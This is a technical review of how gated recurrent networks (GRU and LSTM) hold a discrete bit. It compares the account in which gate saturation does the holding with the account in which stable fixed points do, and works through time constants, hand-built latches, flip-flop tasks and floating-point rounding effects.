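# Gate saturation as a latch for discrete memory in GRU and LSTM networks

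## What a latch must do, and how GRU and LSTM cells update their state

A latch keeps one of a few values until an input changes it, however long that takes. In digital electronics, the value is usually a bit, a 0 or a 1, and the circuit that keeps it is called a latch or flip-flop. A recurrent neural network needs something similar because it reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Anything about an early input that matters later has to survive in that state. The long short-term memory (LSTM) of 1997 and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) of 2014 are recurrent networks with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step and multiplies by other quantities. When the gate on the old state is near 1, the network copies that state almost unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether this gate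 is what keeps the bit, and about how easily training finds such a memory.

### The problem of keeping one bit

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, reduced the problem to a minimal task. The network reads a sequence and must say at the end which of two classes it belongs to. Only the first few inputs carry information about the class, and the rest are random noise. In one experiment, the sequences had 20 steps and only the first 3 mattered. They used the term "information latching" for the long-term storage of definite bits in a network's state. They required that a system that can learn to do this store information for an arbitrary duration, resist noise (including any input irrelevant to the answer), and have parameters that training can find in reasonable time.

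Their task asks for a single bit, once. A memory that a network uses repeatedly has to do a little more, and its behaviour after training comes down to four requirements:

- Hold: the value stays put when nothing relevant happens, for ten steps or ten thousand.
- Ignore: irrelevant inputs do not change it.
- Overwrite on command: the right input replaces the old value, whatever the old value was.
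- Recover: if a small disturbance does get into the state, the state returns to where it was.

A latch must overwrite its stored value when a relevant input arrives and ignore irrelevant inputs, but both kinds often arrive through the same connection. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) describes the resulting conflict in a unit with one ordinary input weight. Training pushes the weight in opposite directions, because it has to admit the value worth storing and keep out the values that follow. The paper proposes a gate that multiplies the input by a factor that can change from step to step.

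Ignoring a disturbance is easy to confuse with recovering from one. A closed gate keeps new disturbances out of the stored value, but it doesn't correct an error that is already there, because it copies the error forward along with the value. Much of the disagreement about gates depends on this distinction.

### The GRU update

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced the GRU as a simpler relative of the LSTM. With bias terms included, as in Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, one step consists of four computations:

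```
update gate   z(t) = σ( Wz x(t) + Uz h(t−1) + bz )
reset gate    r(t) = σ( Wr x(t) + Ur h(t−1) + br )
candidate     k(t) = tanh( Wh x(t) + Uh (r(t) ⊙ h(t−1)) + bh )
new state     h(t) = z(t) ⊙ h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) ⊙ k(t)
```

Here x(t) is the input at step t, and h(t) is the state. The matrices W and U and the biases b are learned parameters, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. σ is the logistic sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input is called the gate logit.

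In the last line, each element of the new state is a weighted average of its old value and the candidate, a proposed new value between −1 and 1. The unit holds its old value when z is near 1 and writes the candidate when z is near 0. The reset gate r affects only how the candidate is computed. When r is near 0, the candidate depends only on the present input, which suits an overwrite that should ignore the old state. When r is near 1, the candidate also depends on the old state.

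Suppose a unit's state is −0.9 and the candidate is +0.96. With z = 0.0067, the new state is 0.0067 × (−0.9) + 0.9933 × 0.96 ≈ 0.95, so the write is complete in one step. With z = 0.9933, the new state is about −0.888. The unit holds its value except for a shift of 0.012 toward the candidate, and this leak continues if z and the candidate stay the same.

Here z always multiplies the old state, but some papers use the opposite convention. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) multiplies the old state by 1 − z and the candidate by z, so a gate near 1 means writing. The two forms are equivalent, since 1 − σ(a) = σ(−a) and flipping the sign of the gate's weights and bias turns one into the other. But a gate bias of +5 favours holding in one convention and writing in the other, so anyone who moves between papers and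 program libraries should check the line that computes the new state. Some versions also apply the reset gate after the multiplication by Uh instead of before it. Chung and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that both performed equally well, and for a single unit the two are identical.

### The LSTM update

An LSTM separates the stored value, called the cell state c, from the output h that the rest of the network sees. In its now usual form, without the extra connections through which some versions let the gates read c directly, the update is:

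```
forget gate   f(t) = σ( Wf x(t) + Uf h(t−1) + bf )
input gate    i(t) = σ( Wi x(t) + Ui h(t−1) + bi )
output gate   o(t) = σ( Wo x(t) + Uo h(t−1) + bo )
candidate     k(t) = tanh( Wc x(t) + Uc h(t−1) + bc )
cell state    c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ k(t)
output        h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh( c(t) )
```

Despite its name, the LSTM's forget gate f preserves the cell's contents when its value is near 1, and it corresponds to the GRU's z. Chung and colleagues point out that a GRU ties the amount of old state it keeps to the amount of the candidate it admits, while an LSTM controls the two independently. A GRU with z = 0.999 therefore admits only a thousandth of the candidate. An LSTM holds a value only if f is near 1 and the product of the input gate i and the candidate is near 0. If f and i are both near 1, the cell acts as an accumulator, adding each new candidate to its stored value. The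 LSTM also has an output gate, which the GRU lacks, that can hide the stored value from other units until it is needed.

The 1997 design had no forget gate. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave the cell a fixed connection to itself with weight 1.0, so the old value always carried over in full and the cell could change only by addition:

```
c(t) = c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ k(t)
```

With the input gate shut, the original LSTM cell holds any value exactly because its self-connection has a fixed weight of 1.0. Overwriting is harder because the correct write depends on the old content. To store −1, the network must add −1 if the cell is empty, but −2 if it contains +1. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) found a related weakness on continual input streams with no marked sequence boundaries. Without resets, the cell state may grow indefinitely until the network breaks down. They added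 the forget gate so that the network could learn to reset the cell. This gate replaces the fixed 1.0 with a computed sigmoid output, which is never exactly 1, so the cell can no longer hold a nonzero value exactly through the self-connection alone.

### Saturation

A gate's logit a determines how close its value σ(a) is to 1. The table gives four cases. The last column shows the slope, σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), which is the rate at which the gate value changes with the logit.

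| Gate logit | Gate value | Distance from 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 0.00034 | 0.00034 |

Raising the logit from 0 to 1 moves the gate by 0.23, but raising it from 8 to 9 moves the gate by only 0.0002. A gate in that flat region is saturated. Gates also saturate near 0, where σ(−5) = 0.0067. For a gate near 1, each further unit of logit divides the distance from 1 by about 2.7. That distance, 1 − z, sets the time constant of a held value, which is roughly 1/(1 − z) steps.

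Saturation protects a held value, because noise that pushes the logit from 8 down to 7 still leaves the gate above 0.999. It also means that a write needs a strong input, one that shifts the logit by 13 to move the gate from holding at 8 to writing at −5. Training adjusts a gate through the slope in the last column, so a saturated gate responds weakly to training. For large logits the slope nearly equals the gate's distance from 1, so reducing the leak also weakens the training signal.

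### Fixed points and bistability

A value can also persist with no gate at all. Take a single neuron whose next state is the tanh of its present state times a weight u:

```
h → tanh(u h)
```

A fixed point is a state that the update maps to itself. It is stable if nearby states return to it. If we plot the next state against the present state, the fixed points lie where the curve tanh(uh) crosses the diagonal. Its slope at the origin is u. For u up to 1, the curve is flatter than the diagonal everywhere else and meets it only at 0, so every starting value shrinks towards 0 and the neuron eventually loses whatever it held. For u above 1, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at the origin but then flattens, because tanh stays between -1 and 1, and crosses the diagonal again on each side of 0.

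At u = 2 the outer crossings lie at about ±0.96. Starting from 0.1, the state goes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 and settles at 0.96. Starting from −0.1, it goes through the same values with the opposite sign and settles at −0.96. Zero is still a fixed point, but it is unstable because the slope there is 2, so small displacements double at each step. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to about a sixth at each step. The neuron is bistable, meaning that it has two stable fixed points under the same input, and the sign of the state stores a bit.

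Bengio and colleagues used this neuron as their latch, with an input added inside the tanh. They noted that inputs below a critical size never flip the stored sign, however long they last, while larger ones flip it if they last long enough. At u = 2 the critical size is about 0.53, so a steady input of 0.5 against the stored sign never flips it, but an input of 1 flips it in three steps. One neuron without gates can therefore hold, overwrite and recover, but it can ignore inputs only when they are small. A large irrelevant input flips it as readily as a command to overwrite would. A gate can block inputs based on their content rather than their size.

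The GRU's candidate is also a tanh of the old state whenever the reset gate is open. Jordan and colleagues analysed a continuous-time version of the GRU and found that a single unit can have one or two stable points. They compared a unit with two stable points to a switch.

A memory can recover from disturbances only if it is discrete, meaning that it stores one of finitely many values. If the only legal values are −0.96 and +0.96, a state of 0.90 must be a disturbed +0.96, and the dynamics can pull it back. If the task is to store a real number, 0.90 may be exactly the right value, and pulling it anywhere would destroy the memory. Storing a real number therefore requires marginal stability, in which some small displacements neither grow nor shrink. The 1997 LSTM cell has this property when its input gate is shut, because every value of c is then a fixed point. The cell can also hold a bit,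 but errors add up. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 enters the cell at each step, the typical error after 10,000 steps is 1, as large as the bit itself. In the bistable neuron at u = 2, the same noise leaves a typical error of about 0.01, no matter how long the bit is stored.

### The flip-flop task

The standard test of discrete memory asks a network for the last value written and for nothing else. It exists in two common forms.

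In the older one, which *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) credits to Sussillo and Barak (2013), each input channel receives pulses of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the value of the latest pulse until the next one. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) describes a three-bit version with sequences of 100 steps and a 5% chance of a flip at each step. Each input is 0 between pulses, and each output must hold its value while the other two channels change. Three bits make eight combinations, so the network needs eight distinguishable states. Some versions make it harder to ignore irrelevant input. For example, Jarne (2021), in *What you need to know to train recurrent neural networks*, adds noise to every input. The training error is the squared distance between the continuous output and its target, so an output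 that drifts from 1.0 to 0.7 during a long wait counts as an error even though the bit can still be read.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, turned the task into a language of five symbols. Three are the instructions w (write), i (ignore) and r (read), and each is followed by a bit, 0 or 1. The bit after r must equal the one after the most recent w. For example, "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0" is valid, but "w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0" is invalid because the most recent write was 1. They compared an LSTM with Transformers, training them on strings of 512 symbols in which 80% of the instructions are ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. A sparser test set has 98% ignores and, on average, only one write per hundred instructions. In the version they report, they score only the predictions after r and treat any accuracy below 100% as a failure.

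The pulse and token tasks are difficult in different ways. In the pulse task without noise, a channel carries no signal between writes. In the token task, the bits to ignore look exactly like the bits to store, and the network must also remember each instruction for one step because it arrives one step before its bit. But a read has only two possible answers, so a stored value can fade considerably before it causes errors. A network can therefore pass the token task with a memory that slowly leaks, provided the test ends before the two values become indistinguishable.

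### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about what keeps the bit in a GRU or LSTM. One explanation is that the saturated gate copies the old value from step to step. Another is that recurrent feedback creates stable fixed points that hold the bit, as in the bistable neuron, while the gate sets how fast the state moves. A third is that the network has a continuum of slow states, none of which strongly attracts its neighbours, and the bit is a position along it. All three mechanisms can produce the same outputs over a wait of a hundred steps. Testing waits far longer than any in training can distinguish them, as can checking whether the state returns after a small perturbation.

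The other dispute is about learning, the third requirement on Bengio and colleagues' list. Chung and colleagues argued that gating helps because, when the gate on the old state is nearly saturated at 1, the error signal that training sends backwards in time can cross many steps without vanishing quickly. Bengio and colleagues had argued in 1994, before the LSTM existed, that if a network uses attractors to latch a bit robustly, this signal shrinks exponentially with the time the bit is held. Saturation also makes the gate itself hard to adjust, since at a logit of 8 the error signal shrinks to about a three-thousandth of its size as it passes back through the gate's sigmoid.

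## The view that the saturated gate itself keeps the bit

On this view, the copying done by a saturated gate is enough by itself to keep a bit. The idea predates both the forget gate and the GRU.

### From the constant error carousel to the update gate

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber came to it from the training side. They took a single unit connected to itself and asked what would let an error signal travel back through it without shrinking or growing. Each backward step multiplies the signal by the slope of the unit's activation function φ and by the weight w of the self-connection, so they required that product to be 1:

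```
φ′(a) · w = 1     for every total input a
```

Because φ has the same slope everywhere, it is a straight line, here φ(a) = a/w. A unit with this function and no other input maps its value y to φ(wy) = y, so the condition on the error also makes the unit keep its value in the forward pass. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber chose the simplest case, φ(a) = a and w = 1.0, and called it the constant error carousel.

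The LSTM cell places this carousel between its input gate and its output gate. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015) describes the value as trapped when both gates are closed, neither growing nor shrinking, and having no effect on the output. In one of the 1997 experiments, LSTM networks remembered for at least 1,000 steps which of two symbols they had seen, despite hundreds of distractor symbols at random positions. That is good evidence that copying can preserve a value over a long delay, but those cells copied through the fixed self-connection, not through a computed gate.

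Cho and colleagues gave the GRU's update gate the same role as the LSTM's memory cell. They compared the unit to a leaky integrator, which keeps a constant fraction of its old value at every step, except that the GRU recomputes the fraction each time. They expected units that capture long dependencies to have update gates that are mostly active, which in their convention means near 1. Chung and colleagues stated the view most strongly, writing that an important feature that the forget or update gate protects "will not be overwritten but be maintained as it is". This describes what the equations allow, and their experiments support it only indirectly because they scored whole networks on music and speech.

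A quite different argument ends at the same gate. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, pointed out that an ordinary recurrent network can lose the ability to learn a task if someone merely inserts a fixed number of blanks between the inputs. They asked what form a network must have if it is to treat a stretched sequence as it treats the original. In continuous time, an ordinary network follows

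```
dh/dt = tanh(…) − h
```

If the input now runs at a varying speed g(t), the chain rule multiplies the whole right-hand side by g(t). Going back to discrete steps gives

```
h(t+1) = (1 − g) h(t) + g tanh(…)
```

This is the final equation of the GRU with z = 1 − g. During a wait, the network's state should barely change, so g approaches 0 and z approaches 1. Tallec and Ollivier interpret 1/g as the network's local forgetting time.

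One of their tests is close to a latch task. The network reads characters separated by padding and, at each character, must output the previous one. When the padding had a constant length, networks with computed gates reached zero loss, but so did networks whose leak was a single learned constant per unit. A constant leak is evidently enough when all the waits are the same length, so success in that case is weak evidence that a gate is opening and closing. According to their derivation, computed gates become necessary when the waits vary.

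### How long a gate holds

Suppose the gate stays at z and the candidate at k for n steps. Subtracting k from both sides of the GRU update gives h(t+1) − k = z (h(t) − k), so each step shrinks the distance between state and candidate by the factor z. After n steps,

```
h(t+n) = zⁿ h(t) + (1 − zⁿ) k
```

After n steps with the gate at z, a fraction zⁿ of the old value remains, so the exact time constant, the time to fall to 1/e, is −1/ln z steps. *Slower is Better* (2021) gives the decay of the LSTM cell in this logarithmic form. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the approximation 1/(1 − f), where f is the forget gate's value. For a gate with logit b, 1 − f is 1/(1 + e^b), so the approximate time constant is 1 + e^b. At b = 1 the exact time constant is 3.2 steps and the approximation gives 3.7. From b = 5 upwards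 the difference is still about half a step, but that is a tiny fraction of the time constant.

| Gate logit b | Gate value | Time constant 1 + e^b | Half-life in steps | Fraction left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.99331 | 149 | 103 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 2,982 | 2,067 | 0.715 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,027 | 15,268 | 0.956 |

The first row matters in practice because a forget-gate bias of 1 is a common starting value, as Gu and colleagues note. A cell that starts there forgets within a few steps. Solving the formula for the logit gives b = ln(T − 1), where T is the desired time constant. A time constant of a thousand steps requires a logit of 6.9, and a million steps requires 13.8. Tallec and Ollivier set the initial gate biases by this rule, drawing T at random up to the longest dependency they expected.

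The strongest point in favor of this view is probably that the required logit grows only with the logarithm of the time the bit must be held. Doubling the time constant of a GRU or LSTM means raising the logit by only 0.69. But the time constant is still finite. Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, call it effectively infinite when the forget gate is near 1, and over a sentence or a paragraph the difference is negligible. Over longer sequences it matters. A sensor that sends one reading per second produces 86,400 readings in a day. At a logit of 10, that is about four time constants, which leaves 2% of the stored value.

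The bias alone determines the time constant only when the other terms in the logit are zero. For LSTM language models processing real text, *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) instead estimates each unit's timescale from its average forget-gate value over test sequences. But this average is a poor way to find latches, because a gate that stays at 0.9999 for 99 steps and drops to 0 on the hundredth has about the same average as a gate that stays at 0.99 throughout. Over the first 99 steps, the first unit keeps 99% of its value and the second keeps 37%.

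The second term in the retention formula, (1 − zⁿ) k, pulls a held value toward the candidate, which need not be 0 during the wait. For example, if a GRU unit with a gate logit of 8 stores −1 and a bias keeps the candidate at +0.5, the state crosses zero after about 3,280 steps and then settles near +0.5, where a stored +1 would also end up. The gap between the two possible states shrinks as 2zⁿ whatever the candidate is, so the bit is still recoverable in principle for a while, but a readout that uses only the sign gets it wrong once the state has crossed zero.

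An LSTM cell can drift further, because its input gate is independent of f. With a constant input gate i, forget gate f and candidate k, the cell approaches i·k/(1 − f). An input gate of 0.01 and a candidate of 0.1 add only 0.001 per step, but at a forget logit of 8 the cell ends near 3, three times the size of the bit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber warned that the cell state drifts if its inputs are mostly of one sign, and they countered this early in training by biasing the input gate toward zero. Feedback from the held state into the candidate changes where the cell ends up, and the rival view starts from this feedback.

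### A one-unit GRU latch

A single GRU unit with hand-set weights can act as the latch if the two commands arrive on separate input lines. Let p be 1 when the command is "write +1" and m be 1 when it is "write −1"; each is 0 otherwise. All recurrent weights are zero, so the reset gate has no effect.

```
z(t) = σ( 8 − 16 p(t) − 16 m(t) )
k(t) = tanh( 3 p(t) − 3 m(t) )
h(t) = z(t) h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) k(t)
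```

At rest the gate logit is 8 and the candidate is 0. A pulse on either line takes the logit to −8 and the candidate to tanh(±3) = ±0.995. Starting from an empty unit with h = 0, a write, a long hold and an overwrite look like this:

| After step | What happened | Gate z | Candidate | State h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write +1 | 0.0003 | +0.995 | +0.995 |
| 101 | 100 steps of silence | 0.9997 | 0 | +0.962 |
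| 1,001 | 900 more steps of silence | 0.9997 | 0 | +0.711 |
| 1,002 | write −1 | 0.0003 | −0.995 | −0.994 |
| 2,002 | 1,000 steps of silence | 0.9997 | 0 | −0.711 |

The overwrite takes one step and leaves only a three-thousandth of the old value, so the result hardly depends on what the unit held before. During silence, the value halves about every 2,070 steps but keeps its sign, because the candidate is exactly 0. The unit's only stable fixed point at rest is the empty state, and both stored values decay toward it, so the unit meets the definition of a latch only up to some length of wait.

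The usual tests are unlikely to reveal this. In the three-bit flip-flop task with a 5% chance of a flip at each step, flips are about 20 steps apart on average, and the unit loses 0.7% of its value in that time.

The time constant grows quickly with the weights. Doubling every weight and bias in the unit raises the resting logit to 16 and the time constant to 8.9 million steps. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes a theory of saturated networks in which the weights grow without bound. Sigmoid and tanh then become step functions, and the network becomes much like a finite automaton. In that limit the hand-built unit is a perfect latch, with a gate of exactly 1 at rest and 0 during a write. Real networks have finite weights. Gu and colleagues remark that LSTM gates were meant to be switches that are either on or off, but fail to become so in practice. They blame the starting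 values and saturation itself.

The same unit can ignore inputs that look exactly like the ones it should store. Let one line v carry a stream of values, +1 or −1 at every step, and let a second line w be 1 only when the present value is to be kept:

```
z(t) = σ( 8 − 16 w(t) )
k(t) = tanh( 3 v(t) )
```

Each ignored value now moves the state by at most 0.0007. If the ignored values are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical displacement stays near 0.013 however long the wait. In the worst case, every ignored value is opposite to the stored one, and the state crosses zero after one half-life, about 2,070 steps.

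This protection depends on a clean control signal. If the latch with lines p and m holds −1 and the p line is stuck at 0.25 instead of 0, the gate logit falls to 4, the time constant falls to about 55 steps, and the candidate rises to 0.64. The stored sign has flipped after 52 steps. Unlike the bistable neuron, the gated unit has no critical input size below which the sign is safe.

### The same latch in an LSTM cell

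An LSTM cell needs two gates where the GRU needs one, so set the forget gate to the formula for z above and give the input gate the opposite logit:

```
f(t) = σ(  8 − 16 p(t) − 16 m(t) )
i(t) = σ( −8 + 16 p(t) + 16 m(t) )
```

Since σ(−a) = 1 − σ(a), the input gate is always 1 − f. With the same candidate, the cell state c takes exactly the values in the table. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same identity to show that Tallec and Ollivier's initial biases, which have opposite signs for the two gates, make an LSTM with a zero state behave like a GRU. An open output gate passes tanh(c), about 0.76 just after a write, to the rest of the network. Shutting the gate brings this output close to zero without changing c.

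The LSTM equations do not force the forget gate to drop during a write, and if it doesn't, the latch breaks. Leave f at σ(8) throughout, open only the input gate on a pulse, and send three commands in a row:

| Command | Cell state with f near 1 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| write +1 | +0.995 | +1 |
| write +1 | +1.989 | +1 |
| write −1 | +0.994 | −1 |

After the third command the cell has the wrong sign because it has counted the pulses. Counting is useful for other tasks, and Lipton and colleagues describe a cell that learns to count objects by adding a fixed amount each time one appears. But a latch has to keep only the last write, however many came before it. The 1997 cell, which has no forget gate, has this fault built in. Gers and colleagues reported that standard LSTM failed on continual versions of several benchmark problems and that LSTM with forget gates solved them easily.

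A latch in an LSTM holds its bit when the forget gate is near 1 and writes a new one when the gate is near 0. Common practice is to start training with the gate near 1, so the network still has to learn to close it. *Understanding LSTM* (2019) recommends positive starting weights for the forget gate, which put it close to 1.0 at the beginning of training and make the cell behave as if it had no forget gate.

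### Why one signed pulse line is not enough

Both hand-built latches received their commands on two lines. In the pulse version of the flip-flop task, each bit has only one input line x, which is +1 or −1 for a write and 0 otherwise. A single unit that relies on its gate alone cannot store the bit using only this line.

The gate logit of a lone GRU unit is a linear function of the input and the unit's own state, w·x + u·h + b. Let h₊ and h₋ be the two states that stand for the two values of the bit. They can be any two numbers. Four situations put demands on the gate:

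| Situation | Gate logit | Required |
|---|---|---|
| holding h₊, no pulse | u·h₊ + b | high |
| holding h₋, no pulse | u·h₋ + b | high |
| holding h₊, pulse −1 | −w + u·h₊ + b | low |
| holding h₋, pulse +1 | w + u·h₋ + b | low |

The two logits at rest sum to u·(h₊ + h₋) + 2b. The two logits during flips have the same sum, because their w terms cancel. The sum at rest must be positive, since a gate near 1 needs a positive logit, but the sum during flips must be negative. No choice of w, u and b satisfies both conditions, so no such unit exists.

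The average logit during the two flips always equals the average logit at rest. If both resting logits are 8, at least one flip happens at a logit of 8 or more, where a pulse can move the state by no more than 0.0007. For example, with w = 16, u = 0 and b = 8, a −1 pulse takes the logit to −8 and writes properly, but a +1 pulse takes it to 24 and saturates the gate further. Scaling all the weights up by the same factor doesn't help, because the signs of the four logits stay the same. The same contradiction arises for the forget gate of a single LSTM cell, with the cell's output in place of h.

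If the gate stays high all the time and each pulse changes the state slightly, the unit adds up the pulses. Like an LSTM cell whose forget gate never drops, it stores the wrong bit after two writes of +1 and one of −1, because their sum is still positive.

The proof is narrow, and there are several ways around it. Two input lines suffice, as the hand-built latches show, because a pulse on either line can then lower the logit. More units also suffice. Two helper units without recurrent weights, both with gates held near 0 so that they write at every step, can split a signed line in two:

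```
up   = tanh(  10x − 5 )     near +1 only on a positive pulse
down = tanh( −10x − 5 )     near +1 only on a negative pulse
```

A third unit with gate logit −8 − 8·up − 8·down and candidate tanh(1.5·up − 1.5·down) then repeats the two-line latch, one step late. At rest both helpers are near −1, so the logit is near 8 and the candidate near 0. The remaining option is feedback in the candidate. The bistable neuron holds a bit and flips it through a single signed line without a gate. A GRU unit with the right recurrent weight can do the same with z near 0, but then the feedback keeps the bit instead of the gate.

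The proof implies that when a trained GRU solves the pulse task, any unit that holds a bit either relies on other units to prepare its gate or relies on feedback to help hold the bit.

### When rounding makes the gate exactly 1

The sigmoid never reaches 1, but a computer rounds its value to a limited number of digits. In a format with s significant bits, the numbers just below 1 are 2^(−s) apart. A gate value within half that distance of 1 rounds to 1, which happens when the logit exceeds about (s + 1) ln 2.

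Standard 32-bit arithmetic has 24 significant bits. Of the two common 16-bit formats, half precision has 11 significant bits and bfloat16 has 8, because bfloat16 uses more of its bits for the exponent. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes bfloat16 as having 8 exponent bits and 7 stored mantissa bits, and an implied leading 1 provides the eighth significant bit.

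| Format | Gate rounds to 1 above logit | Largest gate below 1 | Longest finite time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 17.3 | 1 − 2^(−24) | 16,777,216 |
| 16-bit half precision | 8.3 | 1 − 2^(−11) | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 6.2 | 1 − 2^(−8) | 256 |

These thresholds assume that the program rounds the true sigmoid value. If it instead computes 1/(1 + e^(−b)) step by step, the gate reaches exactly 1 at slightly smaller logits, about 16.6, 7.6 and 5.5, because floating-point numbers just above 1 are spaced twice as widely as those just below, and the sum 1 + e^(−b) rounds to 1. The gate does not round to 0 until the logit is negative and much larger in magnitude, because floating-point numbers are spaced much more closely near 0.

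When z is exactly 1, 1 − z is exactly 0, so the old value passes through unchanged and the candidate has no influence. The GRU unit then behaves like an LSTM's constant error carousel with the input gate closed. The hand-built latch with its logit of 8 would hold forever in bfloat16, because its gate rounds to 1. A gate stored in bfloat16 can't produce any finite time constant longer than 256 steps. Rounding can also shorten a memory. In half precision, correct rounding gives the same latch a gate of 0.99951 instead of 0.99966, which reduces its time constant from 2,982 steps to 2,048.

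Many programs compute the update at higher precision and round only the stored state. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) examines this arrangement in the recurrent parts of newer language models (Mamba-2 and gated-delta layers), where serving software calculates in 32 bits and may store the state in bfloat16. If one step changes the state by less than about one part in 512, rounding to the nearest number cancels the change. In the paper's simulation of a leaky memory, decay stops below this rate. Just above it, the memory decays at 0.17 times the true rate in one case and 1.39 times in another, and the rate is nearly right from about four times the threshold. The same arithmetic applies to a slow leak in a GRU. A GRU gate with a logit of 8 leaks one part in 2,982 per step, which is well below the threshold.

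The freeze depends on the rounding rule. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average correct, so the simulated memory decays on average at its true rate, however slow. Under rounding to nearest, a frozen unit holds any representable value equally well, so if a disturbance shifts the value, the unit keeps the shifted one.

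## The view that stable fixed points keep the bit and the gate only sets the speed

In the hand-built GRU latch, both stored values leak toward zero, the empty state. On the rival account, if the candidate depends on the held state, the state can drift toward the stored value instead, and the bit then lasts as long as nothing disturbs it too strongly. Jordan and colleagues develop this view most fully. In their analysis, feedback through the candidate determines where the state settles, and the update gate sets how quickly it gets there.

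### From the GRU update to a differential equation

Take a GRU that receives no input. Subtracting h(t) from both sides of its update gives the change over one step:

```
h(t+1) − h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ ( k(t) − h(t) )
```

To pass to continuous time, Jordan and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by a step length Δt, so that Δt = 1 gives back the GRU. They then divide by Δt and let it shrink to zero:

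```
dh/dt = (1 − z) ⊙ ( tanh( U (r ⊙ h) + b ) − h )
```

U and b are the recurrent matrix and bias of the candidate, and both gates still depend on h. De Brouwer, Arany and colleagues (2019) independently derived the same equation in *GRU-ODE-Bayes* to model patient records with irregular measurement times. They point out that a state starting between −1 and 1 stays there. At h = 1 the bracket cannot be positive, because tanh never exceeds 1, and at h = −1 it cannot be negative.

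At a fixed point dh/dt is zero. Every element of 1 − z is positive, so this can happen only where the bracket vanishes:

```
h = tanh( U (r ⊙ h) + b )
```

The update gate does not appear in this condition, so no gate setting can create, remove or move a fixed point. The same is true of the original GRU, because its one-step change contains the same bracketed term.

A gate near 1 produces slow points. If z is 0.9997 and the candidate differs from the state, the state still moves, but very little per step. In the hand-built latch at rest, every state except 0 is a slow point. Jordan and colleagues conclude that the state eventually leaves such regions unless rounding freezes it there.

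### One unit has one stable state or two

For a single unit, U is just a number u. If the reset gate stays constant, only the product w = r·u matters, and the unit follows

```
dh/dt = (1 − z) ( tanh( w h + b ) − h )
```

Its fixed points are those of the ungated neuron with weight w. There can be at most three. The slope of tanh(wh + b) − h is zero in at most two places, so the function itself is zero in at most three. This leaves three possible portraits:

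- One stable fixed point, which every starting state approaches.
- One stable fixed point and one half-stable one, which attracts states on one side and repels them on the other.
- Two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them.

Jordan and colleagues state the same limit of three fixed points for a reset gate that varies with the state. Their printed proof shows that the candidate curve has at most one turning point. That alone would not rule out a fourth or fifth crossing of the diagonal, so the limit is a little less certain for a varying reset gate than for a constant one.

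With zero bias, the unit is bistable when r·u exceeds 1. A GRU without any biases has r = 0.5 at the origin, so u must exceed 2. Kanai, Fujiwara and Iwamura (2017), in *Preventing Gradient Explosions in Gated Recurrent Units*, found the same number for whole networks. They proved that the zero state of a GRU without biases is stable if U stretches every vector by a factor of less than 2. They enforced this limit during training to avoid sudden changes in the dynamics, and they also wanted the network to be able to forget everything without input. In a single unit with a constant reset gate and no biases, their limit rules out a bistable latch.

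The weight also decides how firmly the unit holds its bit. Suppose an input adds a constant s inside the tanh, against the stored sign. One of the two stable states disappears when s reaches

```
√( w (w − 1) ) − artanh √( 1 − 1/w )
```

where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

| Weight w | Stable states | Input shift that removes one | Share of a small error left after one ungated step |
|---|---|---|---|
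| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 1.30 | 0.03 |

At w = 2, let the unit hold −0.96 and raise the shift slowly from 0. The stored state rises to −0.71, while the unstable fixed point moves down from 0 to the same place. At a shift of 0.53 they merge into a half-stable point, and beyond that both disappear. This is a saddle-node bifurcation (a bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of fixed points as a parameter varies smoothly). The only remaining fixed point is positive, so the state crosses over, and when the input ends it settles at +0.96. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) describes the same transition in reverse, with tanh and sigmoid units going from one fixed point to three as the weight grows, provided the bias lies within a certain interval.

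Just past the threshold, a slow point remains where the fixed point vanished. At w = 2, an ungated unit takes about 37 steps to pass it when the shift is 0.01 above the threshold, and about 370 steps when the shift is 0.0001 above. During those steps the unit appears to hold a value that is no longer stable. The candidate produces these slow points at any gate value, but a gate near 1 multiplies the number of steps by 1/(1 − z).

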